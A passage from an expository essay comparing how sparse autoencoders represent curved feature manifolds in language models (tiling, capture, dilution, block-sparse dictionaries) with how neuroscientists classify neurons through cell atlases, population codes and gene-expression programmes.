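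The best way for an SAE to represent the circle therefore depends on the sparsity budget. If only one atom can be active at a time, the SAE needs many atoms, each covering a short arc, but if two can be active, a small group that spans the plane is enough. In practice, the budget applies to the whole activation, so a second active atom for the circle takes the place of an atom for some other feature. If the dictionary has three atoms for the circle, activating a second one reduces the average squared error by 29% of the circle's variance. With seven atoms, the reduction is only 6.5%. A larger dictionary therefore favors tiling, even if the budget stays the same.

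Engels and colleagues found that two training runs can return different atoms for the same feature, because no set of directions on an evenly filled circle is more natural than another.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Usha Bhalla, Thomas Fel and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, extended this reasoning to other shapes in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. They model an activation as

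x = m₁ + m₂ + … + m_s

where each m is a point on a different manifold, and only a few of the model's many manifolds contribute to any one activation. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray. Bhalla and colleagues treat the sum as a working model and do not claim that language models follow it exactly.

Suppose a manifold lies in a flat space of k dimensions, where k is 2 for a circle and 3 for a helix. An SAE captures the manifold if one fixed group of at most k atoms reconstructs every point on it with small error. The alternative is tiling, which takes two forms. In shattering, the atoms divide the manifold into nearly separate patches, and moving along it switches one atom off and the next one on. In dilution, several atoms are active at every point, and the active sets overlap heavily from one point to the next. The total number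 of atoms is then much larger than k, often by a factor of about ten, and no small group of them reconstructs the whole manifold.

By the strict definition, an SAE cannot capture even a full circle around the origin, because k is 2 and covering the circle with positive strengths takes at least three atoms. The useful distinction is whether a group's size depends on the number of dimensions or grows with the length of the curve.

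Bhalla and colleagues also prove a theorem about when capture is possible. It has three conditions:

- The dictionary contains k atoms that span exactly the flat space in which the manifold lies.
- The SAE rebuilds points on the manifold with little error.
- No two atoms in the dictionary have a cosine similarity of 1/(2k − 1) or more, ignoring its sign.

An idealised procedure that picks the best atoms one at a time will then rebuild the whole manifold from those k atoms, with an error of the same order as the SAE's.

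The first condition assumes much of what we want to find out. The third is strict, limiting the similarity between atoms to 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions, such as the character count in Haiku. It excludes a tiling of seven evenly spaced atoms, whose neighbours have a similarity of 0.62. The theorem also replaces the SAE's trained encoder with an idealised procedure that allows negative strengths. It therefore describes dictionaries that would make capture possible, but gives no reason to expect training to find one.

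### Artificial shapes with a known answer

To see what SAEs learn in training, Bhalla and colleagues generated data from 48 known shapes, six each of circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat disks and line segments. They gave each shape a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space and made each data point by summing one point from each of four shapes. They then trained SAEs with 512 atoms on two million data points, with limits ranging from 3 to 25 active atoms per data point.

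The capture score measures how much of a shape's variance can be rebuilt using only the few atoms whose directions best fit that shape. The score was highest with a budget of about four atoms. It was lower with smaller budgets, because unrelated shapes shared atoms, and with larger ones, because many redundant atoms were active at each point and the shapes became diluted.

A best budget of four is surprisingly low. The shapes span 2.6 dimensions on average, so four of them together span about ten, and capturing them all should take about ten active atoms. The SAE with a budget of four came closest to capturing the shapes, but it may still not have captured them. When the researchers instead grouped atoms that were active together, the groups matched the true shapes best with budgets of about 8 to 16, which is closer to the ten expected from the number of dimensions.

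The dictionary was also about four times as large as capture required, since the 48 shapes span 126 dimensions in total. This left plenty of spare entries for tiling. Nobody knows how many dimensions a real language model's features span, so nobody can choose the matching dictionary size or budget in advance.

### Years, days and colours in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues ran a test on layer 19 of a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, where each activation has 4,096 numbers. They wrote prompts that varied mainly in one quantity, including 150 about temperatures, 99 about ages, 199 about years and roughly 900 that each gave a colour's numerical code and asked for its name. The principal components of the activations showed smooth shapes, including a helix for years and a bowl-shaped surface for colours, arranged by hue and lightness.

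The researchers then moved activations in small steps between the averages for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and the probabilities of the relevant words changed smoothly. This shows that position on the shape affects the model's output. But it is weak evidence that the shape is continuous, because the probabilities are a continuous function of the activation and would change smoothly even between two isolated points.

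The SAEs had five designs. One used the ordinary penalty on the sum of the strengths, and the other four had a target of 64, 128 or 256 active atoms per token. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and the researchers focused on SAEs that explained at least about 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added atoms one at a time, starting with the most useful, and measured how much of the manifold those atoms rebuilt.

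None of the designs achieved compact capture on average, because the fit kept improving as atoms were added well beyond the number of dimensions that the manifold occupied. Each atom rebuilt a small, nearly straight patch, and adding more patches gradually recovered the curve. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the SAEs preserve the manifolds but dilute them across many atoms.

Many of the atoms had a recognisable role. For days of the week, different atoms responded most strongly to different days. For years, some atoms responded to particular decades, while others responded to years with a particular last digit.

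The last-digit atoms may be evidence that dilution is less severe than it looks. In a long run of years, the decade and the last digit are almost independent, so by Engels and colleagues' definition they could be two features instead of one irreducible feature. Feucht and colleagues found circles with a period of ten in this same model, so it plausibly represents digits separately. An SAE that assigns different atoms to the decade and the digit might then be dividing the year correctly. Similarly, the prompts about days also gave a time of day, which could account for some of the additional atoms.

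Individual atoms differed considerably between SAE designs. But when the researchers compared only activations from a known manifold, the arrangement of the points was very similar across SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for SAEs trained from different random starting points. The atoms that changed between runs still fell within the same low-dimensional regions of activation space.

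We would expect this instability if each run tiled the same curve from a different starting point. We would also expect it if the region were flat and had no preferred axes, so it isn't specific evidence for curves. The unstable atoms contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, and most of them responded to rare surface details of the text, so the instability may have little to do with prominent features such as years and days.

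### Finding the atoms that belong together

If a manifold is spread over many atoms, researchers have to find those atoms before they can see its shape. Engels and colleagues found the circle of days by grouping atoms with similar directions. This method can fail when atoms capture a manifold, because they may be perpendicular to one another, and when atoms tile a circle, because those on opposite sides point in opposite directions.

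Bhalla and colleagues group atoms by when they are active instead. Simply counting how often two atoms are active together can be misleading, because both may accompany a third. For example, atoms for "goalkeeper" and "stadium" might often be active together only because each tends to occur with an atom for football. The researchers therefore use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. Let s_i be +1 if atom i is active and −1 if it is not. The probability of a whole pattern of active and inactive atoms is then proportional to

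exp(sum over pairs of J_ij s_i s_j + sum over atoms of h_i s_i)

The number h_i accounts for how often atom i is active overall. The coupling J_ij measures the direct association between atoms i and j after the model has accounted for all the others. It is positive if the two atoms tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. If football explains the whole association between "goalkeeper" and "stadium", their coupling is zero.

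After fitting the couplings, an algorithm looks for groups of atoms that are strongly coupled, whether positively or negatively. The researchers then check whether the activity of each group varies mainly along a few dimensions, as it should if the group represents a manifold. The signs of the couplings indicate how the SAE represents the manifold. They are mostly positive under capture, because the same atoms are active everywhere on the manifold, and mostly negative under shattering. Dilution produces a mixture of signs, which makes its groups the hardest to find. The method is therefore least reliable for dilution, the kind of representation that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama.

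One test compared five measures of association on nine atoms, the three most relevant to each of three manifolds: colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings clearly separated the three sets of atoms, and so did a simpler measure, the probability that one atom is active given that another is. Similarity of direction did not. With only nine atoms, the test can't show whether the Ising model improves on the simpler measure enough to justify its added complexity.

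When applied to a whole SAE, the Ising method recovered groups of atoms for temperature, colours and political bias without being given those concepts as targets. It also found a group nobody had specified, related to measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. But Bhalla and colleagues warn that the method is unreliable, because an atom that responds to several unrelated things links groups that should be separate. They recommend it as a workaround until better dictionaries are available.

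In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), who are at Columbia University rather than Goodfire, generated data from 64 line segments and 64 curved shapes, adding four at a time, and measured how much of each shape's variance an SAE recovered. Individual atoms recovered 36% on average, partly because one direction contains only half the variance of an evenly filled circle. Grouping the atoms by a measure similar in purpose to the Ising couplings raised the average to 65%, or 59% when some shapes tended to occur together.

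So grouping helps when the data are sums of separate shapes. But Jerpelea and Ananthram tried Ising couplings and other correlations on SAEs trained on real vision models "without great success". They give few details, and a negative result on images may not apply to text. Still, the result supports the warning from Bhalla and colleagues.

### Feature splitting and missed rare features

Researchers had noticed a related problem, called feature splitting, before they studied manifolds. When they enlarged a dictionary, training often replaced one atom with several narrower ones. Bhalla and colleagues trace this to *Towards monosemanticity* in 2023 and to work by Chanin and colleagues in 2024. The three apostrophe atoms that Cunningham and colleagues found could be an example of feature splitting.

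Splitting an atom can make a dictionary more informative, as when a larger dictionary replaces a single atom for pets with separate atoms for cats and dogs. We would expect this splitting to stop once each kind of pet has its own atom. But a curve has no natural last division, so splitting can continue as long as it reduces the loss, much as the list of somatostatin types has grown with larger atlases.

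The narrower atoms also take up space in the dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked when they would crowd out rare features altogether. Let p_i be the share of activations in which feature i occurs, and L_i(n_i) the average loss on that feature when n_i atoms represent it. Training has to divide N atoms among the features so as to minimise

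p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

If every feature is a single direction, one atom is enough to represent each feature. The best dictionary of N atoms then has one for each of the N most common features, and enlarging it adds rarer ones. On a manifold, each additional atom may lower the loss a little further. Suppose a manifold occurs in one activation in a hundred, and another atom would lower the loss on it by 0.001. That atom would lower the overall loss by 0.00001. The first atom for a feature that occurs once in a million activations can lower the overall loss by about 0.000001 at most. Adding the atom to the manifold would therefore reduce the loss more, even though the manifold already has many.

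To study larger dictionaries, Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls in proportion to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls in proportion to n^−β. If β is greater than α, the number of features that the SAE finds grows in proportion to the number of atoms. If β is less than α, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. A single manifold can cause the problem. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were single directions. An SAE with 100 million atoms found just 3 million features, because nearly all its atoms went to the manifold.

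Whether this happens in practice depends on how quickly the loss on a manifold stops falling. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on a circle and found that the loss decreased slightly until there were dozens of atoms. The sparsity penalty explains why it can fall even after the reconstruction is perfect. If two neighbouring atoms rebuild each point exactly, the average sum of their strengths is

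tan(π/n) / (π/n)

This is 1.27 for four atoms, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24, and it can never fall below 1. After the first eight or so, adding atoms lowers it very little. Surfaces with more dimensions can be tiled with many more atoms before the gains run out. On the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling slowly at 10,000 atoms, with a β of about 0.05.

All the points on these spheres were the same distance from the centre. When the researchers let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving once the SAE had roughly two atoms per dimension. The SAE had apparently learned one atom for each of the two directions along each axis, as in the four-atom solution for the circle. The encoder's cut-off probably explains the difference. To respond only to a short arc, an atom needs a cut-off that excludes points further round, but a cut-off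 that suits points at distance 1 will be too high at 0.5 and too low at 2. Atoms along the axes can use a cut-off of zero, so they work at any distance.

Michaud and colleagues regard this result as probably the strongest argument that manifolds do not cause serious crowding. Real features seem to vary in strength. In GPT-2, for example, the days of the week form a shape closer to a cone than a flat circle. But the dilution in Llama shows that real SAEs don't always converge to two atoms per dimension, so varying strength may limit tiling without preventing it.

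The frequencies of real features are even less certain. Michaud and colleagues ranked the atoms in two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, by how often they were active. Frequency fell as a power of rank, with an exponent of −0.57 in one SAE and −0.74 in the other, and they infer that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the exponent is −(1 + α), so α would be between about −0.4 and −0.3. Taken literally, this would put the SAEs on the harmless side of the threshold, although the theory assumes that α is positive. Atom frequencies are also an unreliable guide to feature frequencies, since tiling turns one common feature into many rarer atoms.

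A more direct check is to look for atoms that point in almost the same direction, as neighbouring atoms should if many of them tile a low-dimensional manifold. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, only about 10 to 100 atoms had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE that the researchers examined more closely, which had about 262,000 atoms, the neighbours of these atoms were never active, so the pairs were not dividing a curve between them. Many of the active atoms responded to single digits or letters, which the researchers could not explain.

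A circle needs at least 26 evenly spaced atoms before neighbours become that similar, so this check rules out very fine tiling of circles but would miss a circle divided among ten atoms. On a surface with seven or eight dimensions, tens of thousands of atoms could fit without any two being that close. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs miss rare features because of manifolds. The evidence suggests that simple curves, such as those for days and years, are not a major cause, though larger surfaces might be.

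### Preserved shapes and unknown concepts

An SAE can dilute a manifold without losing it. If every reconstructed point lies within ε of the original, the distance between any two points changes by at most 2ε. An accurate SAE must therefore preserve the shape, whatever its individual atoms look like. Bhalla and colleagues make the same argument, but they criticise how SAEs organise the shape.

The strength of this guarantee depends on the accuracy of the reconstruction. An explained variance of 85% is an average over all activations, so the reconstruction could lose a curve that accounts for one-thousandth of the variance without noticeably changing that figure. It could also lose bends smaller than ε from an otherwise intact curve. The argument therefore requires checking the fit on each manifold separately, as Bhalla and colleagues did.

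Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) offer a different defense of SAEs in *Position*, arguing that they are more useful for discovering concepts nobody has specified than for detecting or controlling known ones. Much of the recent pessimism about SAEs comes from tests of detection and control. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers using SAE atoms did no better than classifiers using the original activations across 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that asking a model in the prompt to discuss a concept worked better than increasing the strength of an SAE atom.

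Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds help explain such failures, because strengthening one atom pushes an activation off a curve instead of along it. This may be true for a concept such as temperature, but the failures could also have other causes. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, as Peng and colleagues point out, so a classifier that uses it starts at a disadvantage even if every feature is a straight direction. Language models are also trained to follow instructions, which makes prompting hard to beat.

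In discovery tasks, the researcher doesn't know which concepts to test. For example, someone might want to know what makes people click on a news headline. An SAE provides a list of candidate concepts, and the researcher can check which of them predict clicks. Similarly, in the work on line breaks in Haiku, the atoms led Gurnee and colleagues to quantities they had not found with probes.

This is a good reason to keep using SAEs, but it applies less well to an unknown manifold than to an unknown direction. A reader who finds separate atoms for the 1920s, the 1930s and years ending in 7 can tell that the model represents dates, but may not realise from inspecting the atoms one at a time that they belong to a single curve. For less familiar quantities, it could be hard to recognise even that the atoms are related.

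### Dictionaries built from groups of atoms

Instead of grouping atoms after training, researchers can build the groups into the dictionary. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call the result a block-sparse featurizer. Each block contains a small number of atoms, say three, and contributes

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃

to the reconstruction. Training limits how many blocks are active, and a block that is active can use all its atoms. In the main versions, the blocks with the largest values of √(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²) are the active ones. The strengths can be negative, so a block of two atoms can represent a whole circle. Every point on a circle centred on the origin also has the same chance of activating the block, which removes the incentive to divide the circle into arcs.

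Grouping atoms into blocks can also shorten the description of an activation. Suppose a dictionary has 3,000 atoms and 30 of them are active. Identifying which ones takes about 239 bits if any combination is possible. If the atoms come in 1,000 blocks of three, identifying the ten active blocks takes about 78 bits. This saves bits only if the atoms in a block are useful together. Otherwise, the SAE needs more active blocks to achieve the same fit.

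Fel and colleagues measured this trade-off on the vision model DINOv3. Their description lengths included the strengths and the remaining error. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single atoms, and blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest. Even when allowed 16 dimensions, blocks used only about three on average. In an older vision model, InceptionV1, one block represented curved lines at every orientation, whereas individual neurons and SAE atoms each covered a narrow range of orientations.

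On artificial sums of known shapes, a single block recovered between 93% and 97% of a shape's variance. But the data followed the same assumptions as the method, and the researchers, like Bhalla and Michaud, worked at Goodfire, so Jerpelea and Ananthram's independent test is useful. On their artificial shapes, blocks recovered 77% of the variance on average, compared with 65% for the better method of grouping SAE atoms after training. The advantage was larger when some shapes tended to occur together, because this lowered the grouping methods' scores but not the blocks' score.

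Some shapes were still split between two blocks, with each block covering different dimensions of the shape rather than different stretches of it. This happened even when the dictionary had exactly one block for each shape. In other cases, up to three unrelated straight features shared a single block. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting by making overlapping blocks compete during training, which raised the share of shapes recovered well from 77% to 90%. They also tried mixing blocks of different sizes, but features kept ending up in blocks of the wrong size. In real vision models, most of the features they examined were spread over several blocks.

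*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) describes another approach, which links groups of dictionary atoms to labelled objects in images during training. This could help with known objects, but it needs existing labels, so it loses some of an SAE's advantage in finding unknown concepts.

These tests of blocks used artificial data or images, so they don't show how well blocks would recover years or character counts from a language model. Results for a related method called MFA show that replacing single directions with larger units is not enough. MFA assumes that each activation comes from one low-dimensional region, whereas blocks can be added together. In Bhalla and colleagues' tests on Llama, MFA explained only about 55% of the variance. On Fel and colleagues' artificial data, where every point was a sum of several shapes, it recovered only 38% of the variance, but decoding its regions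 as a sum raised this to 88%.

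## How far the comparison between neurons and model features holds

Cell atlases and SAEs both produce lists of discrete units, but they start from different kinds of data points (cells and activations) and their units are of different kinds (clusters and dictionary atoms). These differences limit what we can infer about a curve in a language model from a gradient among neurons.

### Cells compared with activations

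Hard clustering gives each cell one label, whereas an SAE gives each activation several atoms, each with its own strength. One can write clustering as an SAE in which exactly one entry of the code z is nonzero and that entry is always 1, so the reconstruction zD is the centre of a single cluster. A label from an atlas of 5,322 clusters carries at most 12.4 bits (log₂ 5,322). The earlier example of 30 active atoms from a dictionary of 3,000 carries up to 239 bits, not counting the atoms' strengths.

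The two kinds of data point also differ in how long they last. A cortical neuron can live as long as the mouse does, and its cell type should describe it throughout. An activation exists only while the model processes one token at one layer. A model's weights, neurons and attention heads do last, and researchers could sort these by their connections, as Matsliah and colleagues sorted fly neurons. In this respect, the counting heads and boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku are closer to cell types than any SAE atom.

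Neurons and model features also differ in measurement error. If sequencing detects ten molecules of a gene in a typical cell of some type, random sampling alone makes the count vary with a standard deviation of about 3 (√10). Sequencing also destroys the cell, so researchers can't repeat the measurement and average the results. Activations have no such error, so an intermediate activation is not due to sampling error, although other features of the text may have caused it.

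The largest practical difference is how easily researchers can intervene. Engels and colleagues moved activations around the circle of days by adding and subtracting vectors, and Gurnee and colleagues used the same method to move them along the character count. To do the same to a neuron, a laboratory would have to change the expression of many genes in the right proportions in a living cell.

Cell culture comes closest to this, although it changes a neuron's surroundings instead of choosing a direction in gene space. In *Identity crisis*, Yang, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) took neurons from the cortex of newborn mice, grew them in a dish for two weeks and sequenced their nuclei. They used eight automatic methods to match the cells to families in the mouse visual cortex at several ages. The cells best matched those of 14-day-old mice, and in that comparison 80% of the cultured neurons fell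 into clusters whose labels the methods mostly agreed on. All the major families were still recognisable.

Other parts of the transcriptome changed a good deal. The cultured neurons expressed more genes for energy production and protein synthesis than neurons in the brain, and fewer for communication at synapses. Neurons of the same family also varied more in culture, though poorer sequencing of the cultured cells could explain part of this. Two clusters, one apparently excitatory and one inhibitory, could not be confidently matched to any family.

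These results suggest that a neuron stays in the same family when its surroundings change drastically. They don't show what would happen if it moved along one gradient within the family, because the culture altered many genes at once. Excitatory neurons from the deep layers also became scarcer in culture and Pvalb neurons more common, perhaps because some kinds survive better in a dish. Some of the apparent changes in gene expression could therefore come from which cells survived. With a language model, researchers avoid this problem by running the same text with and without the intervention.

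### Continuous variables in a population of neurons

Brain activity can also represent a continuous quantity, such as position, without depending on gradual differences in gene expression. The pyramidal cells of CA1 show both kinds of continuity. They have lasting differences in gene expression that change gradually from the dorsal to the ventral end of the hippocampus. Many of them are also place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. Together, place cells with different preferred spots can represent any position in a room, and their activity changes as the animal walks.

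Head-direction cells are a simpler example because they encode a single angle. Each cell fires most when the animal faces one direction and less as the head turns away from it. Khona and Fiete (2021) review the ring attractor model of these cells in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*. An attractor is a set of states that a system returns to after a small disturbance.

The neurons can be pictured in a ring, ordered by the direction to which each responds most strongly. Neurons close together on the ring excite one another and inhibit the rest. If a few neighbours become slightly more active than the others, they strengthen one another's activity and suppress the rest until the ring settles into a single bump of activity. The strength of each connection depends only on how far apart the two neurons are on the ring, so the bump can rest at any angle. It stays in place when the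 input stops, so the network retains the direction.

In the model, two copies of the ring move the bump to follow the animal's turns. Each copy's connections are shifted slightly, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise. When the head is still, the copies balance each other. A turn drives one copy harder than the other, and the bump moves in the direction of that copy's shift until the turn ends.

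A ring of eight neurons can represent far more than eight directions. Suppose neuron i prefers the angle θ_i, and its firing rate when the animal faces the angle θ is

r_i = 1 + cos(θ − θ_i)

Draw an arrow of length 1 towards each neuron's preferred direction, multiply it by the neuron's firing rate and add up the arrows. If N neurons have evenly spaced preferences and N is at least 3, the sum is

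(N/2)(cos θ, sin θ)

Some neurons fire at rates that depend on the direction an animal is facing. One neuron's rate leaves the angle ambiguous, but the rates of the whole population determine it. Neuroscientists call this a population code.

The evidence for such a ring in the brain is strong. According to Khona and Fiete, recordings show that the activity of the rodent head-direction network, which has several thousand neurons, lies on a one-dimensional ring and soon returns when it drifts off. The ring keeps its shape during REM sleep, when the animal is not turning its head, so head movements cannot be producing the pattern. In the fruit fly, the corresponding network forms a physical ring, and its wiring matches the model with two shifted copies.

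In the model, a continuous set of states can also break down into a discrete one. If the connections are uneven enough, the bump can no longer rest at every angle and slides into one of a limited number of stable positions. Khona and Fiete note that many discrete stable states packed close together can in practice behave almost like a continuum.

Two cells in the ring could have identical transcriptomes and still prefer opposite directions, because the preference depends on their connections. An atlas could correctly place all the cells in the ring in one cluster whether or not they represent direction continuously. Likewise, the gradual change in gene expression among somatostatin neurons does not show that these neurons encode a continuous variable. The neurons that Nellen and colleagues studied differ gradually in function, but these are also differences between cells, whereas an encoded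 variable changes from moment to moment.

### Atoms as tuned units

An activation corresponds more closely to the state of a whole neural population at one moment than to a single cell:

| | Cell atlas | Recording of a neural population | SAE on a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data point | a cell | a moment | a token at one layer |
| Axes of the space | genes | neurons | entries of the activation |
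| Point between two others | a cell between two types | an intermediate value, such as a direction | an intermediate value, such as a character count |
| Discrete units | clusters | neurons | atoms |

When an SAE tiles a curve, its overlapping atoms behave much like tuned neurons. Multiplying the code z by the dictionary D is the same arithmetic as multiplying each neuron's firing rate by an arrow and adding the results. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* describes atoms on the curve of years as reminiscent of neural tuning curves.

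A tiled curve is therefore poor evidence that a model sorts its inputs into types. Ten atoms for the character count do not imply ten kinds of count, just as eight head-direction cells do not imply eight kinds of direction. When a larger dictionary splits the atoms on a tiled curve, the result is more like recording from additional neurons with intermediate preferences than like discovering new cell types.

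Tuned neurons exist whether or not anyone records from them, while training an SAE creates its atoms, and the atoms' tuning depends partly on the SAE's design. In the same study, SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest atoms tended to divide the space around the days of the week by angle, like slices of a cake, while those with the ordinary sparsity penalty tended to divide it with straight boundaries. A neuroscientist's choice of electrode does not change neurons' tuning curves in this way. The comparison is closer when the model's own neurons respond to particular ranges, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found for positions in a line of text.

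Language models also lack the dynamics of a ring attractor. For Khona and Fiete, the decisive test of an attractor is whether its states persist after the input that selects them is gone, since a population's activity can lie on a ring simply because its input does. A model computes each layer from the one before it, so activations at one layer have no feedback loop that could hold them in place. One can therefore read a position from the circle of days as one would from a population code, but the model does not maintain that position the way the brain does.

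Researchers can test whether brain states are discrete by disturbing the activity and watching where it settles, but a layer of a language model lacks the dynamics this test needs. In part of the mouse motor system, activity moves towards one of two states while the animal waits to make a choice. When experimenters disturbed the activity, it either recovered or jumped to the opposite state, and after a jump the mouse made the wrong choice. Intermediate states did not last, which is good evidence that the two states are discrete. In a language model, nothing at a given layer pulls an activation placed halfway between Wednesday and Thursday towards either day. Later layers might treat halfway points as one day or the other, but researchers would have to trace the calculation to find out.

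### Gene programmes that combine within a cell

Clustering is not the only way to analyse transcriptomes. Matrix factorisation describes each cell as a mixture of gene programmes, which are sets of genes that rise and fall together, and one cell can use several programmes at once. This makes it a much closer counterpart of an SAE. Kotliar, Veres and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying gene expression programs of cell-type identity and cellular activity*, model a cell's transcriptome x as

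x ≈ u₁g₁ + u₂g₂ + … + u_Kg_K

Each g is a programme, which lists how strongly it involves each gene, and each u is how much the cell uses that programme. All the numbers are zero or positive. The sum has the same form as the one an SAE uses to rebuild an activation from its atoms.

Programmes have the greatest advantage over clustering when properties combine freely. Suppose a tissue contains ten cell types, and cells of any type can switch five activities on or off independently, such as dividing or responding to a lack of oxygen. Describing every combination takes 10 × 2⁵ = 320 clusters but only 15 programmes, one for each type and one for each activity. SAEs have the same advantage over clustering texts.

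Kotliar and colleagues use factorisation to separate cell type from cell state. In their terms, an identity programme occurs in cells of one type, whereas an activity programme can occur in any cell doing a certain thing. A dividing liver cell uses both its identity programme and a programme for division. Clustering can confuse the two. In a study of laboratory-grown human brain tissue, the original researchers had labelled one cluster "proliferative precursors". Factorisation showed that it contained several types of cell, including immature muscle cells and dopamine neurons, which clustering had grouped together because they were all dividing.

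The researchers tested the method on artificial data with 15,000 cells, 13 cell types and one activity programme shared by four types. When they allowed 5% of the genes assigned to the programme to be wrong, factorisation found 61% of its genes. Clustering found slightly fewer, 56%, even though the researchers gave it an unfair advantage by using the true answers to assign cells to clusters. Clustering also wrongly attributed some of the programme's genes to the cell types that used it.

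For neurons, Kotliar and colleagues used 15,011 cells from the visual cortex of mice that had grown up in the dark and then spent zero, one or four hours in the light. The algorithm had no data on which mice had seen light. It found 20 programmes, and the researchers interpreted 14 as identity programmes and six as activity programmes. Three of the activity programmes increased after exposure to light. One appeared within an hour. The other two appeared mainly after four hours, one in the upper layers of the cortex and one in the deeper layers.

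A programme resembling the upper layers' late response (r = 0.645) also appeared in 1,573 neurons from adult mice that had not been through the experiment. It was active in more than 40% of the excitatory neurons in layer 2. Ordinary activity in a mouse's cage can therefore leave a clear pattern in its neurons' transcriptomes, and an atlas made from such mice may record some of this pattern as a difference between cell types. The remaining activity programmes are harder to interpret. The researchers linked one to neuropeptide secretion and another to synapse formation, but they call these links speculative.

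### Deciding whether a programme is a type or a state

Kotliar and colleagues classed a gene expression programme as an activity, rather than part of a cell's identity, if very different types of cell used it. Under this rule, a state that only one cell type can enter would be wrongly classed as part of that type's identity. They acknowledge that a cell's position along a gradient of shape does not fit clearly into either category.

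How long a difference between cells lasts doesn't reliably show whether it marks a type or a state either. The Transmitter's *Where do cell states end and cell types begin?* describes a transcriptome as a snapshot, which cannot by itself distinguish a permanent identity from a passing state. Chemical marks that regulate the genome can keep genes silent for a cell's whole life, and they broadly agree with clusters based on RNA. But experience can change these marks in mature neurons, and some states that follow experience last a long time. The essay leaves open whether a gradient across a brain region consists of many subtypes or of one type whose cells adapt to their surroundings.

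Language models have no close equivalent of this problem, because an activation has no lasting identity to separate from its state. But in both fields it is hard to choose how many units to look for. Factorisation requires the number of programmes, K, to be set in advance. *An integrated single-cell RNA-seq map of human neuroblastoma tumors and preclinical models* notes that no existing method could determine this number beforehand, so similar data can yield inconsistent lists of programmes. Kotliar and colleagues found that moving to the next value of K mostly changed individual programmes and left the rest unchanged. Peng and colleagues reported similar stability for many SAE features across dictionary sizes.

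Repeated runs also give different results in both fields. When Kotliar and colleagues ran ordinary factorisation 200 times on the same artificial data, some runs split a true programme in two and others merged several into one. They combined the runs, discarded unusual programmes, grouped similar ones and took the median of each group. This approach could fail for an SAE that tiles a circle. If each run starts its tiles at a different angle, the atoms from many runs fill the circle evenly, leaving no separate groups.

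Kotliar and colleagues described thousands of genes with 20 programmes, whereas an SAE usually has many more atoms than the activation has dimensions. Their factorisation also has no sparsity penalty, and it often assigns cells a small usage of many programmes they probably do not use. Programmes cannot be negative, so the method cannot represent one programme switching off another's genes.

Factorisation handles some continua well. If gene expression changes in a straight line between two extremes, two programmes can describe every cell, with usage shifting gradually from one to the other. But if a gene is nearly silent at both ends and highly expressed in the middle, no mixture of the two end programmes can reproduce the peak, so the algorithm needs a third. A gradient with many such genes would need a series of overlapping programmes, like the atoms that tile a curve.

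### Giving each cell both a type and a position

Other methods build both discrete and continuous variation into the model. Marghi, Gala and Sümbül (2020), in *Mixture Representation Learning with Coupled Autoencoders*, give each cell a discrete type c and a continuous state s. Sümbül also worked on the study of spacing between neurons in the visual cortex. The probability of a transcriptome x is

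p(x) = sum over types c of p(c) ∫ p(s | c) p(x | s, c) ds

To generate a cell, the model picks a type, then a state from the usual range for that type, and then the gene expression that goes with both. With handwritten digits, for example, the type would be the digit and the state might be the width of the strokes, which tends to be greater for some digits than others. Earlier methods often treated state as independent of type. This model allows different genes to vary in different types, unlike Harris and colleagues' factor for hippocampal neurons, which has the same gene weights in every type.

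It is hard to decide which differences between cells belong to the type, c, and which to the state, s. Marghi and colleagues train two or more autoencoders together, giving each a different altered copy of the same cell. Training penalises them for assigning the copies to different types, but not for assigning them different states. Differences that the alterations easily change therefore tend to end up in s, while those that survive the alterations can be part of c.

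The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, adding autoencoders increases confidence in the correct type, and that two are enough if all types are equally common. Neuron types are not equally common, so the proof that two are enough does not apply to the cortex. They applied the method to about 20,000 cortical neurons and 5,000 genes, in data with more than a hundred proposed types. They report that it outperformed comparable models and could identify genes that vary continuously within particular types.

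This describes the motor cortex more naturally than a list of clusters does, because Scala and colleagues found gradients within clearly separate families. But someone still has to decide which alterations preserve type. With images of digits, one can rotate or stretch the digit, but for cells, Marghi and colleagues train another network to generate plausible variations. If these stay too close to the original cell, ordinary variation within a type could look like a difference between types.

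A penalty on disagreement also only weakly discourages false boundaries. Suppose cells are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and divided into two types at the midpoint. If each altered copy moves a cell by a random distance of up to 0.05 in either direction, the two copies fall on different sides for only about 3% of cells. If there were a real gap at least 0.1 wide centered on the midpoint, the copies would never disagree. The penalty is therefore larger for the evenly spread cells, but the difference is so small that other parts of the loss could easily outweigh it.

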